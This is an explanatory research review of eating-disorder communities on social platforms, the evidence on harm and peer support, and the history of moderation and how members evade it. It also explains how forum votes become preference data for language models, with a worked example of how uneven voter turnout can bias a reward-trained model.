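In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) compared what TikTok showed people with what those people liked. They analysed 1.03 million videos delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 healthy people. They identified videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, as well as "toxic eating disorder" videos, similar to pro-anorexia content. For each kind, they estimated how likely TikTok was to show it to a person and how likely that person was to like it.

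A psychotherapist's article, *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, quotes the main results. The feeds of people with eating disorders delivered 146% more appearance videos, 335% more dieting videos and 142% more exercise videos than the feeds of healthy people. They also delivered 4,343% more toxic eating disorder videos, or about 44 times as many.

People with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to like such videos, and the difference in delivery remained after the researchers took likes into account. In a 2026 review, Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the feeds responded more to passive signals, such as watch time. This explanation fits the results, but it is an inference because TikTok does not reveal how much each signal counts. Searches, follows and shares could also have contributed.

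A slight difference in liking could matter a lot if the loop compounds it. Suppose two people start with equal numbers of harmful videos in their feeds, and each update increases the first person's number by 10% relative to the second's. After 40 updates, the first person would receive about 45 times as many. Real feeds may not work this way, and the number of videos a person can watch limits the growth. Still, a small difference in liking doesn't rule out likes as one cause of a large difference in exposure.

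Despite the 44-fold ratio, these videos were rare. *Blurring the Boundaries* examined the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders and found that videos with pro-ED tags made up 1.2% of the average feed. Half of the participants received fewer than 14 such videos in a month, while one received 157. These counts leave out videos tagged as both pro-ED and recovery content, which made up about a quarter of all the videos the researchers identified. A small number of videos could still affect someone who is ill, but most of what these people saw was about neither eating disorders nor recovery.

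Like the tags, the content is mixed. The same study examined 250 of the top posts under ten popular recovery tags and found that half contained material that could reinforce an eating disorder. Some, for example, romanticised the illness or encouraged viewers to compare bodies. A viewer could like one of these posts because it offers hope or because it invites comparison.

Trying to recover can also lead people to harmful content. *Blurring the Boundaries* cites an earlier test on Pinterest in which viewing recovery posts led the platform to recommend posts that reinforced eating disorders. Many of the same people respond to both kinds of post, so a ranking system that groups posts by the interest they attract may treat both as eating disorder content, even though they are very different to someone trying to recover.

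Young people interviewed for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* said that watching a single video led TikTok to show them more of the same, which made such videos hard to escape. One theme of the interviews was "morbid curiosity", which is a good reason not to treat watching as approval. Some respondents to research by Beat, an eating disorder charity, said that their feeds had fuelled their illness, and some pointed out that seeking harmful content can itself be a symptom. These accounts show that people may watch a lot of content they would rather not see, but not how the software works.

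*Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content* (Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel, 2024) tested a similar sequence among 230 students. Students who engaged more with content about appearance and eating were also recommended more of it. Those who were recommended more tended to compare their looks with other people's more often and to have more symptoms. Participants reported on their last 20 recommended videos (Dolan, 2024, *Can TikTok exacerbate eating disorders?*), which is more concrete than giving a general impression. However, the study measured associations, and students who already had symptoms may have sought out the content.

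People can try to break the loop. The 2026 review advises clinicians that not liking harmful videos is unlikely to be enough if watch time still counts. It suggests marking videos as "Not Interested", blocking creators or refreshing the feed, though researchers have yet to test whether these steps work for people with eating disorders. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports that some of the 31 adults in an interview study already blocked or unfollowed accounts and built feeds of supportive posts. Their experience suggests that users can partly control what they see, but that it takes work.

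Votes can drive a similar loop on Reddit because early votes make a post or comment more visible. A record of votes or watch time therefore partly reflects what the platform had already chosen to show people.

### Does the approved content hurt members?

Most researchers have studied what happens to people who belong to these communities or see their content. They have rarely linked the votes on a particular post to the later health of its readers, so the evidence on whether approved content causes harm is indirect.

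The study of r/proED followed real members for the longest time. Feldhege and colleagues used the first figures each member displayed as a baseline and modelled how later figures changed from week to week. Members lost weight on average, as reported earlier, but the model predicted that those with low forum activity would gain weight. Members' desired weight also fell on average, though more slowly, and forum activity did not help predict that change.

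Members' desired weights also moved closer together. Those with higher goals tended to lower them, and those with very low goals tended to raise them. The researchers suggest that members may have adjusted to one another or to the thin bodies in pictures on the forum. The shift could also reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low values to be less extreme when measured again. A member who entered an extreme goal on a bad day might choose a more moderate one a month later without any influence from the group.

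The paper's title refers to "detrimental effects", but the study cannot establish cause. Feldhege and colleagues cite research in ordinary weight-loss communities where more active members also lost more weight. That makes personal motivation a plausible explanation, but encouragement from other members could also play a role in both kinds of community.

The sample may also exaggerate the decline. Of the 5,372 people who displayed this information, 4,101 had only one usable reading, so the researchers had to exclude them. Someone who has lost weight may be more eager to update her figures in a pro-ED forum than someone who has gained it. A randomised trial would have supplied the missing comparison group, but the researchers considered one unfeasible, and assigning people to a harmful community would be hard to justify.

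Kruzan and colleagues studied 268 users of TalkLife, a peer-support app for young people with mental health problems, who had written posts that software flagged as possibly concerning self-injury. Over about three months, the participants completed 697 surveys about how they were doing, and the researchers compared the answers with each person's activity on the app in the preceding week. They counted how often each person posted something with a warning about triggering content (content that might prompt someone to self-injure) and how often they dismissed such a warning to see another person's post. They also checked whether these counts had risen since the previous period between surveys.

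| Activity on the app | Self-injury | Thoughts of self-injury | Intention to self-injure | Ability to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More activity overall | No link found | Less likely | Weaker | No link found |
| More posts with warnings | More likely | More likely | No link found | No link found |
| A rise in posts with warnings | No link found | Less likely | No link found | No link found |
| More viewing of posts with warnings | No link found | No link found | Stronger | Greater |
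| A rise in viewing posts with warnings | Less likely | No link found | Weaker | No link found |

For each one-unit increase in posting content with warnings, measured on a logarithmic scale, the odds that someone reported self-injury were about five times as high. When people viewed more of these posts than they had before, the odds were about 19% lower. But people who viewed more of them overall reported both a stronger intention to injure themselves and a greater ability to resist. One possible explanation is that some people looked at distressing posts when the urge was strong because doing so helped deter them. In the German interviews, seven of the 59 participants said that other people's pictures sometimes motivated them to stop, though the effect did not last, while 18 said that such pictures triggered them.

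These results are uncertain. The estimate for posting has a 95% confidence interval from 1.25 to 23.05, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. For each of five outcomes, Kruzan and colleagues started with 31 variables and removed those that added little. This kind of search can find some links by chance. The surveys also covered the same week as the activity data, so someone might have posted because she had just injured herself, and the post would then have been a sign of distress rather than a cause of it.

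Experiments are better at separating cause from correlation because researchers decide what people see. According to the 2026 review, young women reported lower body satisfaction and self-esteem after watching pro-anorexia, dieting or appearance-focused TikTok videos. In one of these experiments, *#ForYou?*, body satisfaction fell most after pro-anorexia clips, but it also fell after neutral ones. So the pro-anorexia clips probably did some additional harm, but part of the drop had another cause. Lower satisfaction a few minutes after watching is also very different from developing an eating disorder or having one get worse.

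Studies over longer periods give less clear answers. The same review describes a study of 229 Belgian girls over about nine months. It found no significant effect of TikTok use on later body image, or of body image on later use, but it was too small to detect modest effects. In a nine-week study of 252 female undergraduates, those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating, which is evidence that illness can lead people to the content. Disordered eating and engagement with the videos both increased over time, but the analysis could not show whether changes in a student's viewing preceded changes in her symptoms.

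Even the TikTok feed studies differ on whether what people see is linked to their symptoms. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues found that people whose feeds leaned more towards the four kinds of video had more severe symptoms. *Blurring the Boundaries* found no such link for pro-ED or recovery videos among its 42 participants, all of whom had eating disorders. The study could reliably detect only fairly strong links, so a weaker one may exist.

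Content that opposes eating disorders can also cause harm. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case report about a girl whose feed was full of videos meant to combat anorexia. She said they inspired her to restrict her eating. One case cannot show how common this is, but it is a reason not to assume that every recovery video people vote for is safe.

### What peer support gives members

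Many members value these communities for good reasons. In research by Beat, 77% of respondents felt online spaces could be positive for people with eating disorders. Kruzan and colleagues cite a survey of 79 members of an online discussion group about self-injury. Just over 40% said taking part had reduced their self-injury, and 11% said it had led them to start. These are members' own judgements, and people the group had badly harmed may no longer have been there to answer. Still, a policy that treated all such groups as purely harmful would take something useful away from many people.

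The TalkLife results also point to possible benefits. People who posted, commented and liked more had fewer thoughts of self-injury and weaker intentions to injure themselves, though they were no less likely to do so. Support from other users may have helped, or people already doing better may have had more energy to take part. The size of the link is also uncertain because the paper's abstract and results section give different figures for the reduction in thoughts.

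Members can also comfort one another while encouraging recovery. *How a moderated online discussion forum facilitates support for young people* describes a 14-year-old with anorexia who asked other members whether full recovery was possible. One replied that she knew the feeling and was recovering herself. She said recovery would be long and very hard, but possible.

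## How have these communities evaded moderation, and what followed?

Platforms have tried to remove pro-ED content for more than twenty years, and have often removed some peer support too. Many members have responded by disguising their posts or moving elsewhere. Good evidence shows that restrictions change how people post, but the evidence on whether they make anyone safer is much weaker.

### From Yahoo to TikTok

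In 2001, Yahoo hosted more pro-anorexia sites than any other web portal, according to ANAD, an American eating disorder charity. Time's *Anorexia Goes High Tech* reports that the charity asked Yahoo on 26 July to take them down. By 30 July, 21 of an estimated 115 were gone. Yahoo denied responding to the charity and said its terms already allowed it to remove harmful content in extreme cases. The Academy for Eating Disorders' *Position Statements* noted that other hosts, including MSN, had left such sites up.

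The next wave of restrictions came in 2012, after press criticism of blogs that shared images meant to inspire weight loss. The Next Web's *Tumblr bans self-harm blogs that glorify anorexia, bulimia and self-mutilation* (2012) reported that Tumblr acted first, on 23 February. Tumblr restricted only "active promotion or glorification" and praised supportive conversation, according to the rule printed in Smithsonian Magazine's *What Happened to ‘Self-Harm Blogs’ After Tumblr Banned Them?*. Users still objected, and Fox News' *Tumblr bans self harm blogs* quoted one who said they would probably be dead without these blogs.

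On 1 March, Tumblr promised not to act against blogs that documented people's experiences of these illnesses. In *Tumblr Censors Self-Harm Blogs*, The Bottom Line asked how Tumblr would decide what counted as triggering. Pinterest and Instagram announced their own restrictions by May, and Instagram began blocking searches for some tags. In *Beyond the hashtag*, Gerrard (2018) points out that none of the three platforms clearly defined what it meant to "promote" or "glorify" an eating disorder.

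Reddit went further in November 2018 by banning whole forums. Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) record in *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* that r/proED was one of several eating disorder forums banned. Reddit can also quarantine a forum, which puts it behind a warning screen and keeps it out of search results and non-subscribers' feeds.

The table gives the latest rules that Gerrard and Lerman and colleagues describe. Platforms revise their rules often, so the older entries may be out of date.

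| Platform | Rule or practice | Described as of |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Bans the promotion of disordered eating and dangerous weight loss, restricts such content in under-18s' main feeds, and answers some searches with mental health resources | May 2024 |
| Reddit | Volunteers enforce each forum's rules, and the company can ban or quarantine a forum | 2025 |
| Twitter (now X) | Bans content that glorifies suicide or self-harm, but relies heavily on user reports and automated detection | March 2023 |
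| Instagram | Bans content that promotes or glorifies eating disorders, and blocks or limits some tag searches | 2018 |
| Pinterest | Bans content that promotes self-harm, including eating disorders, and shows warnings on some searches | 2018 |
| Tumblr | Bans blogs that promote or glorify eating disorders, and shows a warning before some search results without blocking them | 2018 |

The existence of a written rule doesn't show how well it is enforced, and enforcement is hard to measure from outside. Lerman and colleagues cite a rise in reported violations on TikTok, from 0.087% in 2023 to 3.669% in early 2024, as a sign that the company had stepped up enforcement. The rise could also come from an increase in harmful posts or a new way of counting them.

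### How members get around the rules

Some people evade moderation by changing the spelling of restricted tags or using insider language. Others leave out tags, so tag searches cannot find their posts. Some add profile disclaimers saying they do not promote eating disorders. People also keep backup accounts, or move to another forum or platform when they lose access to the first.

Some people do these things without trying to deceive moderators. Gerrard reads the disclaimers partly as attempts to reassure moderators, but someone who says she is not promoting her illness may mean it. Many people post without tags because they can't be bothered to add them.

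### Altered spellings on Instagram

The best-known study of evasion is *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, by Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016). It covers 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. The researchers identified 17 tags that Instagram had restricted and found about 40 altered spellings of each. Posts with the altered spellings drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments and contained more material about self-harm and isolation.

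The study does not establish that banning words "makes it worse", although the researchers' university made that claim in the full headline of its announcement, Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). People who disguised their tags were probably already more committed to the community, or more ill, than those who gave up.

Suppose that 20 of 100 people posting under a tag write about self-harm. Instagram restricts the tag, and half of the other 80 stop posting. The share who write about self-harm rises from 20% to 33%, although nobody has started writing about it. Researchers would need to follow the same people before and after the restriction to tell whether it did real harm or only changed who was posting.

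Another problem is that the researchers gathered the posts in late 2014, so anything that Instagram or its users had already deleted was missing. If moderators had removed the worst posts under the original tags, the remaining ones would look mild next to the disguised ones.

Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) returned to the same data in *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*. They measured how far each altered spelling was from the original by counting the characters they would have to add, drop or change. They also controlled for each member's usual popularity, the date and the number of tags on a post, since more tags make a post easier to find.

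After these adjustments, using an altered spelling did not by itself predict more likes or comments. Spellings further from the original predicted slightly more likes, but not more comments. Taken at face value, the published figure means about 1% more likes for each additional changed character. Much of the original 15 to 30% gap may therefore reflect who used the altered spellings and how many tags they added, rather than extra approval for disguised posts.

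Stewart and colleagues provide better evidence that the restrictions changed people's spelling. They compared Instagram posts with 4,043 tweets from a period when Twitter did not restrict these tags. Altered spellings appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts and 15.0% of the tweets. After Instagram's restrictions began, the share rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram but did not change reliably on Twitter. A general fashion for odd spellings would probably have raised the share on both platforms.

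However, the 51.9% figure overstates deliberate evasion. The researchers counted any related tag that differed from a restricted one, and some of the most common were ordinary words, including a plural, that a person could use without knowing about the restrictions. The spellings furthest from the originals are better evidence of evasion, and they became much more common over time.

Newcomers drove that growth. The longer individual members stayed, the more they tended to return to standard spellings, while newcomers brought in more extreme ones. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove they belonged. But some may not have been new, because a person who opens another account after a ban looks like a new member in the data.

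An altered spelling is also a poor sign that a post is harmful. Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues (2024) examined 14,816 TikTok videos in *Hidden in Plain Sight* and identified ten popular tags that seemed designed to avoid moderation. All ten appeared mostly alongside recovery tags. When the researchers watched videos with the five most common, they often found recovery advice and warnings about the harm eating disorders cause. Another of the ten, however, led to many videos that glorified eating disorders.

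TikTok had also blocked searches for a mainstream recovery tag, which gave people who support recovery a reason to disguise their posts. The Instagram study could not have shown how common such disguised posts were, because Chancellor and colleagues excluded posts with recovery tags from their data.

### Communities that moved or turned inward

People can also respond to moderation by changing where they post and whom they link to. *Online networks of eating-disorder websites* (Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro, 2013) mapped French sites about anorexia and bulimia in March 2010 and again in March 2012. The first map had 559 sites and the second had 593, but only 296 appeared in both. The sites that lasted had more links than other sites, mostly within their own clusters, and fewer of them connected one cluster to another.

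Casilli and colleagues conclude that censorship pushes communities into closed groups that doctors and charities find harder to reach. In a longer account, *Banning pro-ana websites?*, Casilli calls this the "toothpaste tube effect", because content squeezed out of one place comes out in another. He also describes owners copying their sites in case the originals are removed, which would increase the number of sites without adding members.

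The two maps can't show that censorship caused the change. French hosts were already under pressure before the first map, so it isn't a true baseline. The study also doesn't compare these sites with blogs on an uncensored subject, where half might disappear in two years because their owners lose interest. The Smithsonian Magazine article presents the study as a test of Tumblr's ban, but Tumblr announced the ban only weeks before the second map, and the mapping software worked less well on social networks. Casilli himself calls the site counts "crude approximations".

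### Posts that carry no tags

Most research on evasion starts with tags because researchers can search for them. Gerrard instead found accounts through their profiles and the platforms' own recommendations. She read 1,612 posts from 74 public Instagram accounts and 1,000 posts from 50 Tumblr users. Only 779 of the 2,612 posts (30%) had any tags, with a higher share on Instagram (35%) than on Tumblr (22%).

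So a study that relies on tags could miss most of what these people post. We can't tell from the figures how many left out tags to avoid moderators, because Gerrard had no sample from before the restrictions and no comparison group of people posting about other topics. She also chose accounts whose users identified them as pro-ED in some way, and more secretive users may behave differently.

The platforms often recommended the kind of content that their search restrictions were meant to hide. After Gerrard browsed boards related to eating disorders, Pinterest emailed her suggestions for similar content almost every day. She concludes that blocking a tag has little effect on people already in a pro-ED network, though it may protect a curious newcomer.

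This possible benefit is easy to miss in research on evasion, which mostly covers the people whom moderation failed to stop. Someone who searches for a tag, finds a helpline and never returns leaves no posts to study, while someone who gets around the block may leave hundreds. Gerrard's university told the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, that her work had led to fewer pro-ED posts on Instagram, but the published version of its submission omits the evidence.

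### Is stricter moderation safer?

Lerman and colleagues offer the strongest case for moderation. They compared 2.6 million tweets, 178,000 Reddit submissions and more than 14,000 TikTok videos. They found the closed pro-anorexia groups on Twitter described earlier by looking for users who often reposted one another, then having GPT-4 summarise 200 posts from each of the largest groups. Four of the ten largest promoted eating disorders, and one criticised them.

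On Reddit, by contrast, the researchers traced 18,202 mentions of one forum in another and found that eating disorder forums were connected to forums about mental health, fitness and dieting. They attribute the difference to moderation, which was weakest on Twitter. This is plausible, since Reddit had banned its openly pro-eating-disorder forums and TikTok blocked some searches. Lerman and colleagues also cite a study that found a 500% increase in tweets mentioning self-harm between October 2021 and August 2022.

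But the platforms differ in many other ways. Twitter users can surround themselves with like-minded people by choosing whom to follow and repost, while Reddit is organized into forums by subject. The two maps also measure different things, since the Twitter map tracks reposts between users and the Reddit map tracks mentions between forums, which can be recommendations, mockery or warnings. Lerman and colleagues had no data on which TikTok users interacted, so they could not check for closed groups there.

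The Reddit data begin in January 2019, after the bans, so they cannot show what the bans changed. By then, the forums most likely to form closed pro-ED groups were gone from Reddit, but their members might have regrouped on Twitter or a private site. A platform can look safer in this kind of comparison if it drives its most troubled users to other sites.

*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) cites a study of Reddit's 2015 bans on several hate communities. After the bans, former members who stayed active on Reddit cut their hate speech by at least 80%, which suggests that people don't always carry on as before in a new forum. That figure leaves out people who quit Reddit, though, and the result may not apply to eating-disorder communities, whose members remain ill after losing a forum.

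Together, these studies suggest that a platform can make harmful content harder to find and can break up some of the groups that share it. They do not show how losing those groups affects their members' health, or how many newcomers a ban protects.

### The people who lose support

Feuston and colleagues interviewed 20 adults with eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or communities to moderation. One woman was trying to regain weight when Instagram removed a picture of her because she looked too thin. She felt ashamed and "unworthy to be seen". Another had posted her intrusive thoughts for years and later reread them to see how far she had recovered. She would have lost that record if her account had been deleted.

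Members of r/proED lost a shared archive as well as contact with one another. One participant used to read its advice on getting through a day when she felt unable to eat. Another former member wrote online that she had been trying to recover and now felt like returning to harmful behaviour. Some participants found helpline numbers a poor substitute. One, who had lost an account she had used for nearly ten years, said that being sent a helpline number felt like being told to go away.

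Milder restrictions can silence people too. The moderator of a quarantined forum said that new subscriptions had almost stopped and that members felt watched. A woman who had lost her Tumblr account still read other people's posts but seldom replied, for fear of losing her new one.

The platforms wanted some of this self-censorship. One participant opened a new Instagram account and posted less intense material. Another stopped sharing images meant to inspire weight loss, though she still saved them for herself. Other users were probably better off not seeing those images. But as one participant said, an account ban "isn't gonna make me stop having an eating disorder".

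The interviews are good evidence that removal can hurt people, but they don't show how often it does. Feuston and colleagues recruited only people who had experienced moderation, partly through an eating disorder support community, and they openly regard the r/proED ban as unjust. They could not interview teenagers who never found r/proED because it was gone, and a fair judgement would also have to consider the ban's effect on them.

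The Georgia Tech team suggested two measures short of removal. Platforms could keep tags searchable but show links to help first, or they could suggest recovery terms in the search box. These changes would leave support groups in place, but anyone who scrolled past the links could still reach harmful posts.

### What moderation does to the data

Posts collected from these communities reflect the effects of moderation and evasion. The simplest safeguard is a filter that drops posts containing certain words. In Stewart and colleagues' collection of 2.4 million Instagram posts, 51% had at least one altered spelling and none of the 17 original tags, so a filter for only the original tags would have missed about 1.2 million posts. Adding every known variant to the filter would help for a while, but newcomers kept introducing new ones, and posts without tags could still get through.

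A stricter filter can remove people who aren't promoting eating disorders. A filter that dropped everything with an altered spelling would have discarded many of the recovery videos that Bickham and colleagues watched. Lerman and colleagues found that software for detecting abusive language often flagged the Twitter group that criticised pro-anorexia content, because its members swore and insulted people. Removing their posts would leave a record with fewer objections to eating disorders than the original conversation.

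Removal by a platform is harder to correct, because a developer may never learn what is missing. Suppose a forum's members give a dangerous reply 50 votes and a cautious one 10. If a moderator deletes the dangerous reply before anyone copies the thread, the cautious reply appears to be the members' favourite. If the moderator misses the dangerous reply because it uses insider language, its survival seems to show that everyone found it acceptable. A developer who treats surviving replies as accepted, as in Gerard and Volkova's method, could therefore mistake a platform's decisions for the community's preferences.

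The collection date also affects which votes a dataset contains. Public archives can preserve posts from before a ban, so one developer might train on a forum's full history while another gets only what moderators left up. Neither set of votes is neutral. The full history includes approval for content that the platform later judged harmful, while the later set comes from people who stayed, learned what they could safely say, or came back under another name. If someone returns with a new account, their votes before and after the ban will look like those of two different people.

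## How do votes become training data for language models?

Developers have used forum votes mainly to select the text a language model is trained on and to choose which of two answers its training rewards. The best-known example of the first use dates from 2019. The second use is still common, and it lets a community's approval of a harmful reply influence a model more directly.

### Karma as a filter

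To train GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI needed a large collection of readable web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, was big enough but full of unintelligible pages, and paying people to sort it would have been very expensive. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) instead collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping those whose links had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's score based on votes. They took this as a rough sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The 45 million links, none created after December 2017, yielded slightly over 8 million documents.

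OpenWebText2 is an open remake of the dataset, and its *WebText Background* describes Reddit as "decentralized curation by design". But a link needed a score of only 3 to qualify, and Reddit posts start at 1, so two more upvotes than downvotes were enough. The same threshold applied to every forum. r/proED was open for part of this period, so a page that its members linked to and upvoted could have qualified, though it isn't known whether any did.

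Reddit votes had a limited influence on GPT-2 because they only decided which pages were included in its training data. The model learned to predict the text of those pages, and its training didn't reward it for writing the kind of thing that Reddit users upvote.

### Pretraining a preference model

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used votes to compare answers. Because human comparisons are expensive, they trained their reward models, which they called preference models, first on public data and then on a much smaller set of comparisons made for the purpose.

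The public data included 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor reversed suspected vandalism. For each Reddit pair, the researchers took two comments from the same place in a discussion and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. They removed deleted comments and comments by bots, but don't describe correcting for when people posted. They used only forums they believed had the best data, including some about science, fitness and relationship advice, but none about eating disorders.

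The extra stage helped larger models most when there were few purpose-made comparisons to learn from. It worked better when the researchers simplified the votes, teaching the model to label one comment in each pair good and the other bad instead of ranking them. This version was about 5 percentage points more accurate with 500 comparisons in the final stage, and about 2 points more accurate with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model trained on rankings has to unlearn some of them when it is trained on a different task.

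Later training may partly overwrite what a model learned from forum votes, depending on what that training covers. A few thousand comparisons of summaries and answers to everyday questions might do little to correct a tendency that appears only when someone asks about an eating disorder.

### How SHP turns two comments into a label

In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues tried to correct for the extra votes that early comments get. The dataset contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums. Each example has a question or request and two direct replies to it. A reply's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. The researchers labelled a reply as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still had a higher score.

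Suppose a reply posted at 9 a.m. scores 12 and another posted at 11 a.m. scores 20. The later reply scored higher despite having less time to collect votes, so SHP counts it as preferred. If the scores had been reversed, the researchers would have left the pair out, because the earlier reply's head start could explain the difference. One line on the dataset's page states this rule backwards, but the page's introduction and data fields match the version here.

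The researchers also excluded posts marked as adult content, edited posts, and comments by moderators or the person who asked the question. Each post needed a score of at least 10, and each comment at least 2. They collected no more than 50 comments per post so that a few huge discussions wouldn't dominate the dataset.

They chose forums that met four conditions:

- The forum had at least 100,000 subscribers.
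- Its posts usually asked a question or gave an instruction.
- Its members valued replies for being helpful.
- Its replies had some objective basis and did not rest entirely on personal experience.

The forums chosen for SHP cover subjects such as cooking, law, science and medicine. r/proED, with about 32,000 subscribers, would have been too small to include. The larger of the two self-harm forums that Sukhija and colleagues studied had enough members, but people go there mostly to talk about their own experiences. The choice of forums therefore probably did more than the voting rule to keep encouragement of self-harm out of SHP. SHP's creators say that its labels are about helpfulness and that developers should not use them to reduce harm. They also warn that the preferred reply isn't always the more factual one.

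The Stanford team trained two reward models partly on SHP. The larger one picked the preferred comment in 72.8% of the test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When Gerard and Volkova tested this model on seven of the forums, its accuracy ranged from 65% for baking to 80% for social science. The Stanford researchers warn that a model trained on one forum will do poorly on an unrelated one. A developer who wants a model to sound natural in an eating disorder forum therefore has a reason to collect data from that forum, where SHP's careful choice of subjects offers no protection.

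### What developers use now

Researchers still use SHP. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains language models on SHP pairs and scores the results with one of the Stanford reward models. The same votes helped shape both the training and the test, so a bias in the votes could look like an improvement. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) also evaluates on 1,000 SHP examples. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a larger successor, adds data from Stack Exchange.

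Other collections draw on far more forums. *PrefPalette* (2025) took 10,000 pairs of comments from each of 680 Reddit forums, about 6.8 million in total, and treated the comment with more upvotes as the one the community preferred. Checking the norms of 680 forums by hand would be much harder than checking those of 18.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on a still larger scale, using pairs of answers with different net votes from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, another question-and-answer site. The team first trained a separate reward model for each site on 800,000 pairs. On a test made from chatbot users' choices, the Reddit model picked the answer users preferred 55.1% of the time, and the Stack Exchange model did so 62.8% of the time. The Stack Exchange model also did better on the other four tests, so the team used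 only Stack Exchange for the main experiment, with about 15 million pairs.

They then added this stage to Qwen's internal training process, where it raised scores on five in-house tests by 1 to 8 points. In separate tests of how well reward models recognise unsafe answers, their largest model did not improve consistently.

Wang and colleagues also found that a reward model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board predicted general preferences about as well as one trained on votes from the whole site. This seems to conflict with the Stanford warning about unrelated forums, but both could be right, because votes on mathematics answers may teach a model to recognise a careful explanation without teaching it what bakers like. If general habits of approval carry over this way, a habit of favouring comfort over advice might too, though this experiment did not test that.

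*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes collections such as SHP, which is based on forum votes, as less useful for modelling people's preferences in general. Its own dataset uses comparisons by human annotators instead.

Large developers can also license data from Reddit directly. *Reddit's Structured Approach to Unstructured Data* (nerdingout) quotes a company filing on agreements from January 2024, worth $203 million in total, that provided continuous access to Reddit's content and quarterly data transfers. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Google had a $60 million agreement to help train its language models, and that Reddit's rules barred licensees from using deleted posts and comments.

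According to Times News (2024), Reddit's policy counts karma scores as public content, along with posts, comments and usernames, while private messages are off limits. A licence could well cover scores, then, but this doesn't show that Google or anyone else has used scores to train a reward model, since a licensee could train on the text alone.

The future of these agreements is uncertain. International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) covered reports in July that Reddit would not extend the Google agreement, and The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) noted in August that the company had announced no new ones. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reported that advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so licensing earned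 at most $48 million.

### From comparisons to behaviour

Once developers have pairs of answers, they usually turn them into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each answer a score, r, and calculates the chance that answer a beats answer b as:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function, σ, converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have the same reward, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If a's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, its chance is 75%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. For each pair, Askell and colleagues used the loss log(1 + e^(r(bad) − r(good))), which shrinks as the better answer's reward rises above the other's.

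A language model trained on these rewards without any limit could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's chance of giving answer y, π(y) the trained model's chance, and β the strength of the penalty. The best balance between reward and penalty is:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the values on the right still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The formula follows from the fact that, at the best balance, shifting a tiny amount of probability from answer b to answer a brings no net benefit. Per unit of probability, the shift gains r(a) − r(b) in reward. It costs β · [ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))] in penalty. Setting the two equal gives the odds of one answer against the other:

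π(a)/π(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

DPO is designed to reach the same optimum. Its training objective replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), so the developer can fit the language model directly to the comparisons. An error in the comparisons therefore affects both methods.

### How 15 votes to 5 can mislead a model

Imagine that 100 people in an eating disorder forum read two replies to the same post, one harmful and one supportive. Half prefer the harmful reply and half prefer the supportive one. Those who prefer the harmful reply vote 30% of the time, perhaps because they are more active in the forum, while the others vote 10% of the time. A developer uses the votes to train a model that would otherwise give the harmful reply 10% of the time and the supportive one 90% of the time.

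1. The harmful reply gets 15 votes and the supportive reply gets 5.
2. The harmful reply has 75% of the votes, so the learned gap in reward is ln(15/5) = ln 3.
3. The starting odds of the harmful reply are 10 to 90, or 1/9.
4. With β = 0.5, training multiplies those odds by exp(ln 3/0.5) = 3² = 9.
5. The new odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, so the model now gives the harmful reply 50% of the time.

If everyone had voted at the same rate, the vote would have been tied, the learned gap would have been zero, and the model would still give the harmful reply 10% of the time. The whole increase comes from a difference in turnout. How large it is depends on the penalty:

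| Penalty strength (β) | Odds multiplied by | Harmful replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 81 | 90% |

More generally, the learned gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' sizes plus the logarithm of the ratio between their voting rates. Here the groups are the same size, so the first term is zero and the second is ln 3. Someone who knew both voting rates could subtract the second term, but a record of votes doesn't include those rates.

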